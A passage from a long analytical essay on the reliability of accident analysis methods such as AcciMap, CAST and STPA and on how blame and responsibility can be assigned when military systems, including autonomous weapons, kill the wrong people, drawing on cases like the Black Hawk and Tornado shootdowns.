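A reader of an AcciMap should therefore trust the boxes more than the arrows. Only four of the 30 analysts reached moderate to high agreement with the links they had drawn a month earlier. This is a serious problem because the arrows represent the causal claims. In an AcciMap of the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, a box can list the abolition of a headquarters post, but it takes an arrow to show that this helped to keep the fighter pilots uninformed.

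CAST did better when different analysts were compared, but the test made agreement easier. Participants had 17 causes to sort, compared with 37 for the AcciMap, and were given the control structure. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* acknowledges that agreement would have been lower if they had drawn their own, as an analyst of a weapon has to do. However, only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training, and practised analysts might agree more. The comparison between different people used ten participants with at least five years' experience and took place after a second round of training. This may be why they classified failures more consistently with one another than the whole group did with their own earlier answers.

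The same paper summarises a small healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams drew AcciMaps of one case. The maps had 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams identified causes close to the event more consistently than organisational causes higher up, even though analysts use these methods mainly to learn about the higher levels.

### Agreement with an expert

Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared analyses made with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet against an expert's version. The three methods achieved similar, moderate results, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. All five researchers had helped to develop AcciNet, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The expert's version cannot be fully verified, because no accident comes with a complete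 list of its causes.

In a test of three methods for finding risks in advance, STPA identified more risks than the other two, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate.

Pooling several people's analyses may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested a related method and found that individual participants performed poorly, but that pooling each group's analyses significantly improved validity. Experts who reviewed the participants' "false alarms", the risks absent from the reference list, thought that some might be credible. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. For a weapon that is not yet in service, the extra false alarms are probably acceptable, because analysts can investigate and dismiss them, whereas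 a hazard that nobody listed may be discovered only when the weapon kills someone. Pooling is riskier after an accident, since a false cause may lead to a useless repair or a wrongly accused officer.

### Comparisons of whole methods

Other researchers have compared methods on a single accident using their own judgement instead of agreement scores. Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, applied four methods to the Black Hawk shootdown and rated them on eleven criteria. The methods were AcciMap, STAMP, a classification scheme for human error called HFACS, and EAST, which maps the networks of tasks, people and information in a team. They rated EAST highest. Stanton has helped develop and promote EAST, so this result needs confirmation from people with no stake in any of the four methods.

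Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, compared three methods by applying them to a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England that killed one passenger. The methods were AcciMap, STAMP and one based on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. One researcher did the STAMP and Swiss cheese analyses, the other did the AcciMap analysis, and then they checked each other's work. They rated STAMP's reliability as moderate and AcciMap's as low, based on the guidance available for each method rather than on measurement.

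STAMP took about twice as long as either of the others. It gave the clearest account of the control structure and of why people had acted as they did, but spread the findings over several documents that outsiders would find hard to follow. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese method was still good enough for investigators short of time. This may help explain the gap between the methods researchers recommend and those practitioners use, which *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* discusses.

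### Ranking gaps without probabilities

STPA does not calculate which scenarios are most likely, so an army that could act on only ten of Johnson and colleagues' 65 recommendations would have trouble choosing them. The omission is deliberate, and McCafferty and Bumgardner defend it in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, drawing on their work at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, where they used STPA to plan test flights of a remotely piloted model airliner. They found 73 ways in which 33 control actions could be unsafe. Without probabilities, nobody on the team could dismiss a mistake by saying that the operator would never make it. They had to ask when an operator might, and many orders that seemed foolish looked logical once they imagined the operator receiving misleading feedback.

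Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million uses. But if a power fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses disables all of them, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often.

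These are good arguments against invented precision, but an analyst who has real counts should use them. The Patriot crews' false alarms in 2003, for example, depended heavily on the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles, which no control diagram contains. Without such counts, an analyst can still rank gaps by how severe the loss would be and whether anyone else could prevent it. In the hypothetical loitering munitions example, the missing controller for surrendering crews would rank near the top.

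To keep their list of unsafe orders manageable, McCafferty and Bumgardner removed those that could do harm only after several other things had gone wrong. That may be sensible for a test flight with a small crew and a limited budget, but it is dangerous for a weapon, because serious accidents, such as the loss of the Tornado, often result from several failures.

### Knowing how the story ended

Everyone who analysed the *Sewol* sinking or the Uber crash knew that people had died, and knowing this affects which facts look like causes. Headquarters often abolish posts, usually without a disaster, but analysts don't draw AcciMaps of the cases in which nothing happened.

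CAST reconstructs what each person knew and believed, which makes it harder to blame people for failing to foresee the outcome, but it does not show that the analysis has identified the right causes. To check that, an analyst would have to look at similar units that had no accident. If most of them had also abolished the post, its abolition explains less than it seemed to. CNA's finding that drones in Afghanistan had a higher rate of incidents than crewed aircraft is stronger evidence than a single case because it rests on a comparison, although such comparisons require many records.

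An analysis made in advance avoids hindsight, and an armed force could test it fairly. It could lock away its STPA of a new drone, collect incident reports for several years, and then count how many incidents match the scenarios. The count would be meaningful only if the scenarios were specific. "The operator approves a plan too late" would match many incidents, but "the plan became urgent on the screen and nothing alerted the operator" could easily be wrong.

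### Secret records and official diagrams

The official report on the Grayrigg derailment was public and detailed, but it lacked information that Underwood and Waterson needed. They had to leave the government level of their AcciMap empty and treat the managers of Network Rail, the company responsible for the track, as a single controller. They also could not establish whether years of reorganisation had made the railway more dangerous. An analyst of a military accident often has much less information, and McCarthy's guesses about the officers above the Patriot battery show how easily an author can fill such gaps without noticing.

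Armed forces can give their own analysts access to secret files, but outsiders then cannot check the results. A second team with the same clearance could repeat the most important parts of the analysis. The defence ministry could also publish the control structure without technical details and mark whether each entry comes from documents, interviews or inference, so that a parliamentary committee could at least see how much of it is inferred.

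Even full access to the files does not guarantee an accurate diagram. Before the Grayrigg derailment, a manager forgot to inspect the faulty points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another), but the maintenance records showed the inspection as completed. An analyst relying on those records would have drawn the feedback channel as working when it had failed.

Engineers can also be mistaken about their own machines. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team thought a "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller until they learned that it was an ordinary network switch. In another case, everyone insisted that the aircraft's flaps did not move when the pilot commanded a roll. After they checked the documents, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained a command to move the flaps, but said it had been disabled. An analyst who knew only that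 the command existed would have included a control action that the aircraft never carried out.

The best remedy is to interview people and watch them work. The Norwegian operators' confusion between orders and suggestions would not have appeared on any organisation chart. This takes time, and McCafferty and Bumgardner found STPA much slower than their usual hazard analysis, even after 10 to 15 hours of preparation. But they thought that building the diagram together gave the team a shared and more accurate understanding of the aircraft, which colleagues who were absent could not easily acquire later. An armed force that buys a finished analysis from a contractor may therefore miss much of the benefit.

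### Software whose model nobody can read

Investigators could explain the Patriot's mistake because programmers had written down the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. A neural network trained on images contains no such list, so the analyst may be unable to tell whether it recognises a radar vehicle by its antenna or by the kind of field where most of the vehicles in the training images stood.

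High test scores are not enough to show that a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues point out that a score measures a component under the conditions its testers thought of, while safety depends on the whole system in use. They cite a program that selected patients in the United States for extra medical care, using the cost of past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that this measure had introduced it.

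A system's success in one setting is also weak evidence that it will work in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An army would be making a similar argument if it used a target-recognition program in farmland because the program had worked in the desert.

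An analyst using STPA can still deal with much of this by assuming that the network will sometimes mistake a bus for a radar vehicle, without knowing why, and then asking who would notice and who could stop the strike. As with Verdiesen's Glass Box, nobody has to see inside the network to enforce limits on area and time. The difficulty remains where the network is the only controller that can tell a proper target from a bus. Entering a test score in the diagram as proof that this controller is adequate would be worse than leaving the box blank. The analyst should instead record that nobody knows whether it is adequate, and leave the commander to decide whether to launch on that basis.

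### Signs of a poor analysis

A reader who cannot repeat an analysis can still look for warning signs:

- Nobody who operates or maintains the weapon took part, and the diagram matches the official organisation chart exactly.
- The authors state what senior officers believed without giving a source, or infer it from what the officers failed to do.
- Orders that must arrive within seconds have no times next to them.
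- One person did all the work, and nobody else has tried to reproduce any of the links or classifications.
- The authors dismissed a scenario because it required two things to go wrong at once.
- A learned program counts as an adequate controller because of its test score.
- Every recommendation concerns training or procedures for the crew, although the causes include decisions by designers and headquarters.
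- The report contains no open questions.

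## What a control analysis leaves out about moral responsibility

Even with complete records and an accurate diagram, an analyst could not use a control analysis to determine who deserved blame for a wrongful death. The developers of these methods intended this limit. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, teaches students that "Blame is for the courts" and that they should assume nobody comes to work to do a bad job. But courts, commanders and bereaved families still have to decide who is to blame, and a complete causal account may not settle the matter for them.

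### Why investigators leave blame out

Leveson's reasons for the rule go beyond the risk that investigators stop at the first suitable culprit. People who expect punishment also tell investigators less about what happened, which hampered the inquiry into the Black Hawk shootdown.

Judgements of blame also depend on who is judging and on the outcome. Leveson cites research in which people high up in an organisation tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation. Reports mostly attribute near misses to technical faults, but they more often blame the operator when a similar event causes a loss.

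Arguments about which cause was most important also take time and do little for safety. Leveson prefers to choose repairs by how many losses they prevent and how easily someone can carry them out. After the Tornado shootdown, for example, engineers could tighten the missile criteria without first deciding whether the criteria or the silent transponder had mattered more.

These are convincing reasons for keeping blame out of a safety investigation. Someone may still be to blame, though, and an armed force can hold a separate inquiry to find out.

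### What blame depends on

Someone who contributed to a death is culpable only if they knew or should have known of the danger, could have acted differently, and have no adequate excuse. These criteria overlap with the four conditions for control. A controller's authority and time affect what they could have done, and their feedback and process model affect what they knew. An analyst using CAST therefore collects much of the evidence that a judge would want. But the analyst cannot determine from a control diagram whether someone *should* have known, because that depends on what their job required and how much effort was reasonable.

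The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows the difference. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators restarting the plant kept heating a reactor that was already too hot. Nobody had trained them for a restart, and they thought the alarms were normal. Like everyone else at the plant, they believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they were using to warm it. That was true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites.

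The operators have a good excuse, but the people who analysed the plant's hazards may not. Leveson asks whether news of the earlier incidents never reached Shell's safety information system, whether it was available but nobody at Moerdijk checked, or whether they knew about it and thought it did not apply to their plant. Each answer suggests a way to prevent another accident, but the answers have different implications for blame. If the news never reached them, they could hardly have acted on it. If they never checked, they may have been negligent, depending on whether checking was their job. If they knew and carried on, they have to show that their judgement was reasonable. Their process model was wrong in all three cases, so an analyst who reported only that would not distinguish between them.

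Motives are harder still to establish. Leveson repeats an example in which an operator sweeps the floor because it is dirty, because the supervisor is watching, or because the machine is broken and the operator needs something to do, and an investigator sees the same sweeping each time. Similarly, an operator who watches a munition dive on a bus and does not send an abort command may be confused, may fear a reprimand for wasting the munition, or may want the passengers dead. Letting the strike continue for that last reason is close to murder, but an analyst who assumes that nobody comes to work to do a bad job will not look for it. That assumption is usually right and improves safety investigations, but an inquiry into blame cannot start from it.

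### When every act has an explanation

In 2006 a Comair airliner crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the accident as a worked example, listing each controller's duties, unsafe actions, mistaken beliefs and context. The pilots had chatted for 40 seconds while the rules forbade conversation unrelated to the flight. The analysis gives as context that their bankrupt airline had demanded large wage concessions and that pilots often talked about money. It also cites the bankruptcy as context for the airline's failure to develop a procedure for confirming the runway. The only air traffic controller on duty was short of sleep. The tower's managers had asked for more staff without success, and the organisation above them had budget constraints.

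Each explanation leads to the next level up, and the explanation at the top is a shortage of money that somebody else caused. If context excuses people, it excuses everyone in this example.

The safety scientist Sidney Dekker has defended a similar conclusion. In *The complexity of failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) argue that everyday decisions in organisations "cannot be fairly singled out" for accountability after a disaster, because their link to the outcome is complex and was probably impossible to foresee. For example, before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA had gradually come to treat falling foam as a maintenance issue instead of a safety risk, which at the time was one decision among tens of thousands like it. Dekker and his colleagues also warn that the worse an outcome is, the more blameworthy the acts before it appear.

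The warning is sound, but the argument is too strong. Dekker and colleagues accept that decision-makers can judge how probable an outcome is, even if they can never be certain of it. That is enough for negligence, which the definition they quote limits to cases where someone could reasonably foresee that harm was likely. The planners of the invented loitering-munition mission could not have known which bus would be on the road, but they knew that the traffic map might be six hours old and that a bus could cross the search area in minutes. The officials who abolished a headquarters post before the Black Hawk shootdown had much less reason to expect anyone to die. A causal account can include both decisions, but judging negligence also requires asking how foreseeable the harm was in each case.

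The best reply to the worry about context is that explaining an action does not by itself excuse it. The wage cuts explain why the Comair pilots were talking, but the pilots could still have kept quiet until they were in the air. The slides list the conversation as an unsafe action and give its context, but leave readers to decide without help whether to blame the pilots.

### Personal duties and the Tornado case

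Critics in medicine have complained that a systems approach blames the system to spare the person. Dekker and Leveson, in *The systems approach to medicine*, reply that it does not abolish individual responsibility, because everyone in a system has specific duties. A surgeon has to operate safely, and others have to make sure the surgeon has the necessary help. They cite a surgeon in New Zealand who faced criminal prosecution after several patients died. Few people noticed that, because nobody better qualified was available, he had been forced to operate with medical students as assistants. They argue that prosecuting him did not solve the problem, since most surgeons would have had the same difficulty in those conditions.

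That is a good argument about prevention, but whether the surgeon should have refused to operate depends partly on what would have happened to the patients if he had refused.

The reply also only partly works for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board found no fault with the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules of engagement. Dekker and Leveson would ask who else had duties. The Patriot battalion was supposed to get the transponder codes to the battery, and the RAF wing was supposed to check the aircraft's transponder. If either neglected its task without an excuse, it deserves some blame. But nobody was clearly assigned to fit the missile criteria to the threat from Iraq, or to restrict a battery that had lost its other means of identification. People cannot neglect a duty they were never given, so the reply is weakest where a controller is missing.

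One could answer that somebody should have assigned those duties, and that the joint headquarters had the authority to do so. Whether its officers were to blame depends on what they should have known. A safety analyst would treat the main identification system's repeated failures in training exercises as drift, but a judge would treat them as evidence that somebody had been warned. The judge would then have to find out who received the results and whether they could have acted on them. Dekker and Leveson are therefore right that a systems approach leaves room for personal accountability, but establishing who is accountable for what takes further work.

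They also recommend a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear but some conduct remains unacceptable. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker says that who draws the line between the two matters more than the written categories. He cites a study of American hospitals in which doctors typically found the results of such schemes just, while nurses typically found them unjust. He recommends that people of different ranks who know the work help draw the line. Otherwise, in an armed force, the commander who demanded more strikes per day might decide whether an operator had been reckless.

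### Many hands

The legal scholar Marta Bo defines the problem of many hands as the difficulty of assigning moral or legal responsibility for harm that several people helped cause. In the hardest cases, a group does something gravely wrong although no member has done anything bad enough to deserve serious blame.

Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how an air strike can kill civilians and leave each person involved feeling blameless. The officer who estimates civilian casualties may feel the commander forced an unrealistic figure on them. The commander can believe the expected harm was within accepted limits and the information was good. Everyone can blame the mistake on poor intelligence.

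A causal account can show how much harm several decisions caused together, but it does not by itself divide the blame for that harm. Suppose that, with every safeguard in place, one mission in 1,000 kills civilians by mistake. Five offices each take a shortcut, and each shortcut doubles the risk. The risk is then 32 in 1,000, so 100 missions will lead to an average of 3.2 fatal mistakes instead of 0.1, and the five shortcuts together account for the additional 3.1.

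| How to measure one office's share | Fatal mistakes added per office | Total for five offices |
|---|---|---|
| Its shortcut alone, with the other safeguards intact | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Its shortcut on top of the other four | 1.6 | 8 |

Neither total matches the 3.1 mistakes to be explained. Under the first measure, most of the harm is attributed to no office, and under the second, the offices are responsible for more harm than occurred. The right measure for assigning blame depends on what each office knew. An office that took a shortcut while reasonably believing the other four safeguards were intact accepted a small extra risk. If it knew they were gone, it accepted a risk sixteen times as large by taking the same shortcut.

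The best reply is that a control structure can show who could have seen the combined danger. If all five offices reported to one headquarters, and the reports mentioned the shortcuts, the headquarters knew about a grave danger even though each office knew only about a small one. If the reports did not mention them, the inquiry has to ask whether the headquarters should have checked. Many small faults often turn into one larger fault at a higher level this way. The reply fails if no higher level exists, or if its officers had good reason to believe what they were told. The armed force itself may then be the only candidate for blame, as a body that can change its procedures and pay compensation.

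The law makes this gap wider. Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who points out that a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime either. Heller concludes that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but does not think anyone should treat it as inevitable, and expects AI to add more layers of people and decisions where mistakes can occur.

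### The return of blame and the moral crumple zone

People still demand someone to blame for accidents, even though safety scientists have left blame out of their models. While those scientists were turning to system-wide explanations, prosecutors were pursuing front-line staff after aircraft accidents in Italy, Greece and Spain. One explanation is that an accident without a culprit is frightening, because it suggests that ordinary people doing ordinary work could cause another, and finding one guilty person restores the feeling that somebody was in control. Scott Snook, who wrote a well-known study of the Black Hawk shootdown, felt this fear himself. In a passage that Dekker and colleagues quote, he recalls approaching the evidence angry with the pilots, the controllers and their organisation, and each time coming away "sympathetic and unnerved".

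A related, cultural explanation is that many people in the West still picture error as in the Christian story of the fall, where Adam and Eve receive a clear warning, have time to think and choose wrongly. Models that describe people as constrained by circumstances include little about choice, which leaves guilt to the courts, where it may be judged more crudely. The religious part of this account is speculative, since courts outside the Christian world also punish individuals after accidents. People also look for someone to blame for reasons other than fear, sometimes because a person has done something blameworthy.

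When people look for someone to hold responsible, they often choose whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, but the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology.

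One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they had to infer it from was misleading. The plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes but kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error in their early headlines. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but it still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

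The operator of the hypothetical loitering munitions is in a similar position. On paper the operator can stop any strike, and after the bus has burned, the log will contain no record of an abort arriving. A control analysis is the operator's best defence because it shows that no abort could have arrived in time. An officer who knew this and still told a review board that human supervision made the weapon safe would deserve much more blame than the operator.

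Elish's argument that people blame the wrong person requires some idea of who the right person is, and showing that operators had little control does not settle how much blame they still deserve. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did override a working safety system. Protecting the operator may also leave nobody to answer for the deaths. The proceedings after the Black Hawk shootdown ended with an acquittal and a few disciplinary letters. If this spared those officers from becoming crumple zones, it did not shift the blame to anyone else.

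### Killing that nobody counts as a loss

In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) lets stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable, so a killing that all the consulted stakeholders accept does not count as an unacceptable loss. An army that wanted to destroy a village could use STPA to do so more reliably, by defining surviving villagers as the loss to prevent. If every controller had the authority, feedback, process model and time to do the job, the analyst would find no gaps. Good control would make the destruction morally worse, because everyone involved would have known what was happening and could have refused.

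The best reply is that the list of losses is at fault, not the method. The villagers have a stake in the outcome, so a proper list includes their deaths. Leveson points out that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes of a loss. An analyst who has listed civilian deaths will therefore treat a deliberate order to strike a bus as unsafe, just like a mistaken one.

This works well for civilians if the analyst is independent enough to insist on the list. It works less well for enemy soldiers, whom the weapon is supposed to kill. Some people believe that killing them is wrong if the war itself is unjust, or if the attackers could easily have captured them. An analyst can add those deaths to the list, but only after making a moral judgement that the method does not help with.

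A control analysis also treats a munition diving on a bus as the same hazard whether someone made a mistake or planned a massacre, which removes a distinction that matters for blame. The law of war crimes mainly addresses intended harm, but Bo expects it to place more weight on what people knew and what risks they could foresee, because people will more often supervise an attack than carry it out. Courts would then have more use for control analyses, which record what information each person had.

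A policy that works as planned but accepts too much harm falls between a mistake and a massacre. Bo quotes a report in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a program that marks people as targets for the Israeli military. According to one of the magazine's sources, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. If this is accurate, an analyst might find that the check worked as its designers intended. Setting up so thin a check could still have been gravely wrong, and the blame would fall on whoever chose it and perhaps on those who knew how little they were checking.

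### An answer for the victims

Leveson's 2026 article adds responsibility, authority and accountability to the control loop, with feedback providing at least part of the accountability. A controller therefore accounts for its actions to a controller above it. The families of people killed by a munition are not controllers, so none of this feedback is for them. Once the planners have learned about the bus and started keeping the munitions away from that road, the control loop has worked as intended, even if nobody has spoken to the families.

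Repair matters to victims too. In the PSNet interview, Dekker recalls parents whose baby had died in a forceps delivery asking what the hospital was doing for the obstetrician, who they thought must be in a bad state, and by extension what it would do to learn from the death. Dekker favours meetings between the practitioner and the people harmed, and stresses the importance of acknowledgement and apology. He also describes nurses who can list every fault in the system that contributed to their mistake and still feel guilty, because a patient had trusted them. They do not accept the causal account as a complete excuse, although they have every reason to. Guilt can be misplaced, so this does not prove that they were culpable, but it suggests that explaining an act is different from answering for it.

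An inquiry without blame may still serve families better than a trial, because witnesses who do not fear punishment are more likely to tell the truth. If the analysis lists a strike that nobody can explain to the families as a loss, the ministry has to assign someone to explain it and give that person the records.

A meeting with the victims' families would be harder to arrange after a military strike than in a hospital. The families may live in enemy territory, the records may be secret, and the army may never release the operator's name. Dekker also concedes that most people find it harder to forgive an error when the victim is someone they love. Officials could explain that the munitions were searching near a road because the map was six hours old, but the families may instead want someone to admit that the army should not have launched the munitions with such a map. An official can honestly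 admit this only if somebody has first decided whether it is true.

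## Assigning responsibility with the help of a control structure

An inquiry must use each person's place in the control structure to determine what that person must answer for before anyone can tell the families whether the army was wrong to launch. Philosophers have proposed several ways of doing this, mostly in reply to Robert Sparrow, who argued that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, neither its makers nor its commanders are responsible, and the weapon cannot be. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap.

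### The chain of command and the commander's risk

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armed forces already divide responsibility through the chain of command, in which each level limits what the level below may do. If an army uses autonomous weapons within that system, responsibility for the weapons' actions falls on their creators and on their civilian and military superiors.

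To assign responsibility, investigators need to know more than the levels of the control structure and the orders that pass between them. The AWACS officer who had to approve attacks over northern Iraq had full authority, but the pilots fired before the officer could use it. Judged by rank alone, that officer would be responsible. Investigators also need to know what superiors could have learned in time, and whom to ask about a task that the army never assigned to anyone.

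*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) disputes the premise that commanders lack control. It defines people as controlling an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when they give the order and does not occur when they don't. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in a similar situation the weapon might have bombed another truck or none. But the commander does control whether there is a weapon in the region that might bomb something.

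Himmelreich compares this to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but is plainly responsible. Commanders usually have better intentions, so he adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for the decision by explaining it and perhaps apologising. Blame also requires a fault such as negligence or recklessness.

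That distinction is useful to an inquiry because someone who does not deserve punishment may still owe the families an explanation. Himmelreich takes one part of the control structure, a single order and the range of results it can have, and adds the evidence the commander had and the duties of the commander's role. However, he assumes that different commanders' areas of control do not overlap, and he leaves open what changes when many people decide together.

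In the loitering-munition example, the commander controls whether the munitions fly, while the manufacturer and the planners largely control how dangerous flying them is. Suppose the manual leads the commander to expect that one mission in 1,000 will kill civilians by mistake, but the true figure is one in 50. The commander has to justify taking the expected risk, and whoever kept the true figure out of the manual has to answer for the additional risk. Himmelreich is right that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, but a commander can foresee this without knowing that the operator is unable to stop the third of three simultaneous strikes.

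### Tracking, tracing and the link to design

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that meets this condition would behave differently if children were at the target. The paper also describes a program that responded to the wrong facts, distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

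The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

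Like the process model in the control structure, tracing requires somebody to understand the weapon, but this person must also realise they are answerable for it. Under tracing, operators should check before the mission whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Those who skip the check and later find themselves "locked-in" can be responsible for the result. Designers must make this check possible. The operator of the munitions should therefore ask how many alerts one person can handle, and the manufacturer should make sure there is a way to find out.

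Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which nobody meets the tracing condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The example explains well how an army ends up with a nominal controller, but it is too lenient on the programmers as an account of blame. Someone who knows of a lethal fault and assumes that others will deal with it may be to blame for that assumption, whether or not they feel responsible. An inquiry also has to establish how much power each person had, since an engineer could fully understand a weapon and still be unable to delay its delivery.

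In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) combines these two conditions with Ekelhof's account of how NATO plans an air strike. He therefore uses both halves of the control structure, development and operation. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, he first looks at the briefing before the mission. If the deaths were within the limits that the planners had accepted, he traces them back to the planning. If the weapon exceeded those limits, he examines its history of design and use, and asks whether the engineers made it responsive to the intentions of the people who would deploy it.

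Some deaths result from a poor fit between the plan and the design. In the example, the planners rely on a veto that the timing can make useless. Umbrello warns that accountability gaps can open when people treat the two levels separately, and he wants mission planners on the design teams. Including them might well have prevented the problem, but after a strike, an inquiry still has to find out whose job it was to bring planners and designers together.

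He also concedes that planning may not be enough when a weapon's situation changes, which he expects to happen mostly to weapons on the ground. The munitions have the same problem in the air, because their planners approved only a type of target.

### Joint responsibility

Miller (2025) bases an account of responsibility on cooperation. Suppose an analyst studies drone images of a man digging and concludes that he is planting a bomb, and an operator then fires. The analyst and the operator rely on each other, and both want the man dead only if he is planting a bomb. On this account, each is individually responsible for their own act and, jointly with the other, for the death, and no group mind bears the responsibility for them.

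This account combines the control structure's roles, and the reports and orders that connect them, with a shared aim. On this account, politicians and commanders who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable, and deployed it anyway, are responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. Liability might also extend to people who only failed to prevent or report what others were doing. But Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, so an inquiry that has established joint responsibility still has to decide who deserves blame, and how much.

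His distinctions among weapons with a human supervisor help assign responsibility. With the first kind, the supervisor has enough time and information to judge every strike. With the second, there are too many attackers to judge one by one, but the supervisor can stop the whole engagement. The policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) gives the example of a ship under attack by a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians present. An operator who fails to stop the ship's defences when required is responsible for that failure, and the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon are jointly responsible for its results. With the third kind, the supervisor can physically stop a strike near civilians but has no time for an informed judgement, so the commanders who decided to use the weapon are responsible for the outcome.

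With a 30-second hold, the loitering munitions belong to the first kind as long as no more than two alerts coincide. A third simultaneous alert puts the operator in much the same position as the supervisor of the third kind. An operator could therefore be responsible for ignoring one alert but not for missing the next on the same mission.

Miller also points out that institutions can create responsibilities by redesigning roles. If an army gives a particular officer the task of limiting how many munitions one operator supervises, that officer can be liable for neglecting it. Such a change closes a responsibility gap only for future missions.

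### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can stop after launch. He argues that people control them by setting limits in advance on range, explosive load, place, time and target criteria. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm or construction machinery. An army can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. In his view, such a weapon extends the will of the person who deploys it when used competently, and that person remains responsible.

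On this view, people can control a weapon without being able to predict its exact effects. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from controls the grenade, even though the soldier cannot foresee where every fragment will go. Wood is more worried about programs that recommend targets to people who then stop thinking for themselves. Those people may approve every strike and still have less control than a commander who planned a launch carefully.

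He also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat does not register that a visiting colleague is ill and needs a warm room, but the person who sets it still controls it. If that person forgets about the colleague, they are still in control but have used that control badly. This distinction helps an inquiry, which might otherwise treat every careless launch as one that nobody controlled.

Wood draws on one part of the control structure, the orders that planners and commanders give before launch. He adds three conditions: the people who deploy the weapon are competent, everyone involved acts in good faith, and the weapon does not learn in the field.

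The argument depends mostly on the condition of competence, and perhaps nobody in a large organisation meets it. Wood's deployer both sets the limits and understands what can happen within them. In the example, however, planners set the search area, engineers know the timing, and a commander orders the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise a similar doubt about Roorda's defence of planning, using a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. Requiring generals to consider everything on the list does not make them able to do so. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are.

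If the commander does not understand the weapon well enough, Wood must either conclude that the commander never had proper control, which brings back the responsibility gap, or say that the commander used control badly, and blame the commander for ignorance that other people may have caused. He could reply that an army without competent commanders should not launch such weapons, but that rule, though sound, does not settle whom to blame when an army has broken it.

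### Five entries for every gap

None of these proposals gives an inquiry everything it needs, and a control analysis cannot settle blame alone because it does not establish what people should have known. But an inquiry can build on the analysis. It takes each missing or nominal controller, identifies the people who might have closed the gap, and records five things about each of them:

1. **Duty.** Did this person have to fill the gap, or report it to somebody who could? For a missing controller, the inquiry starts with whoever assigns tasks at the level above.
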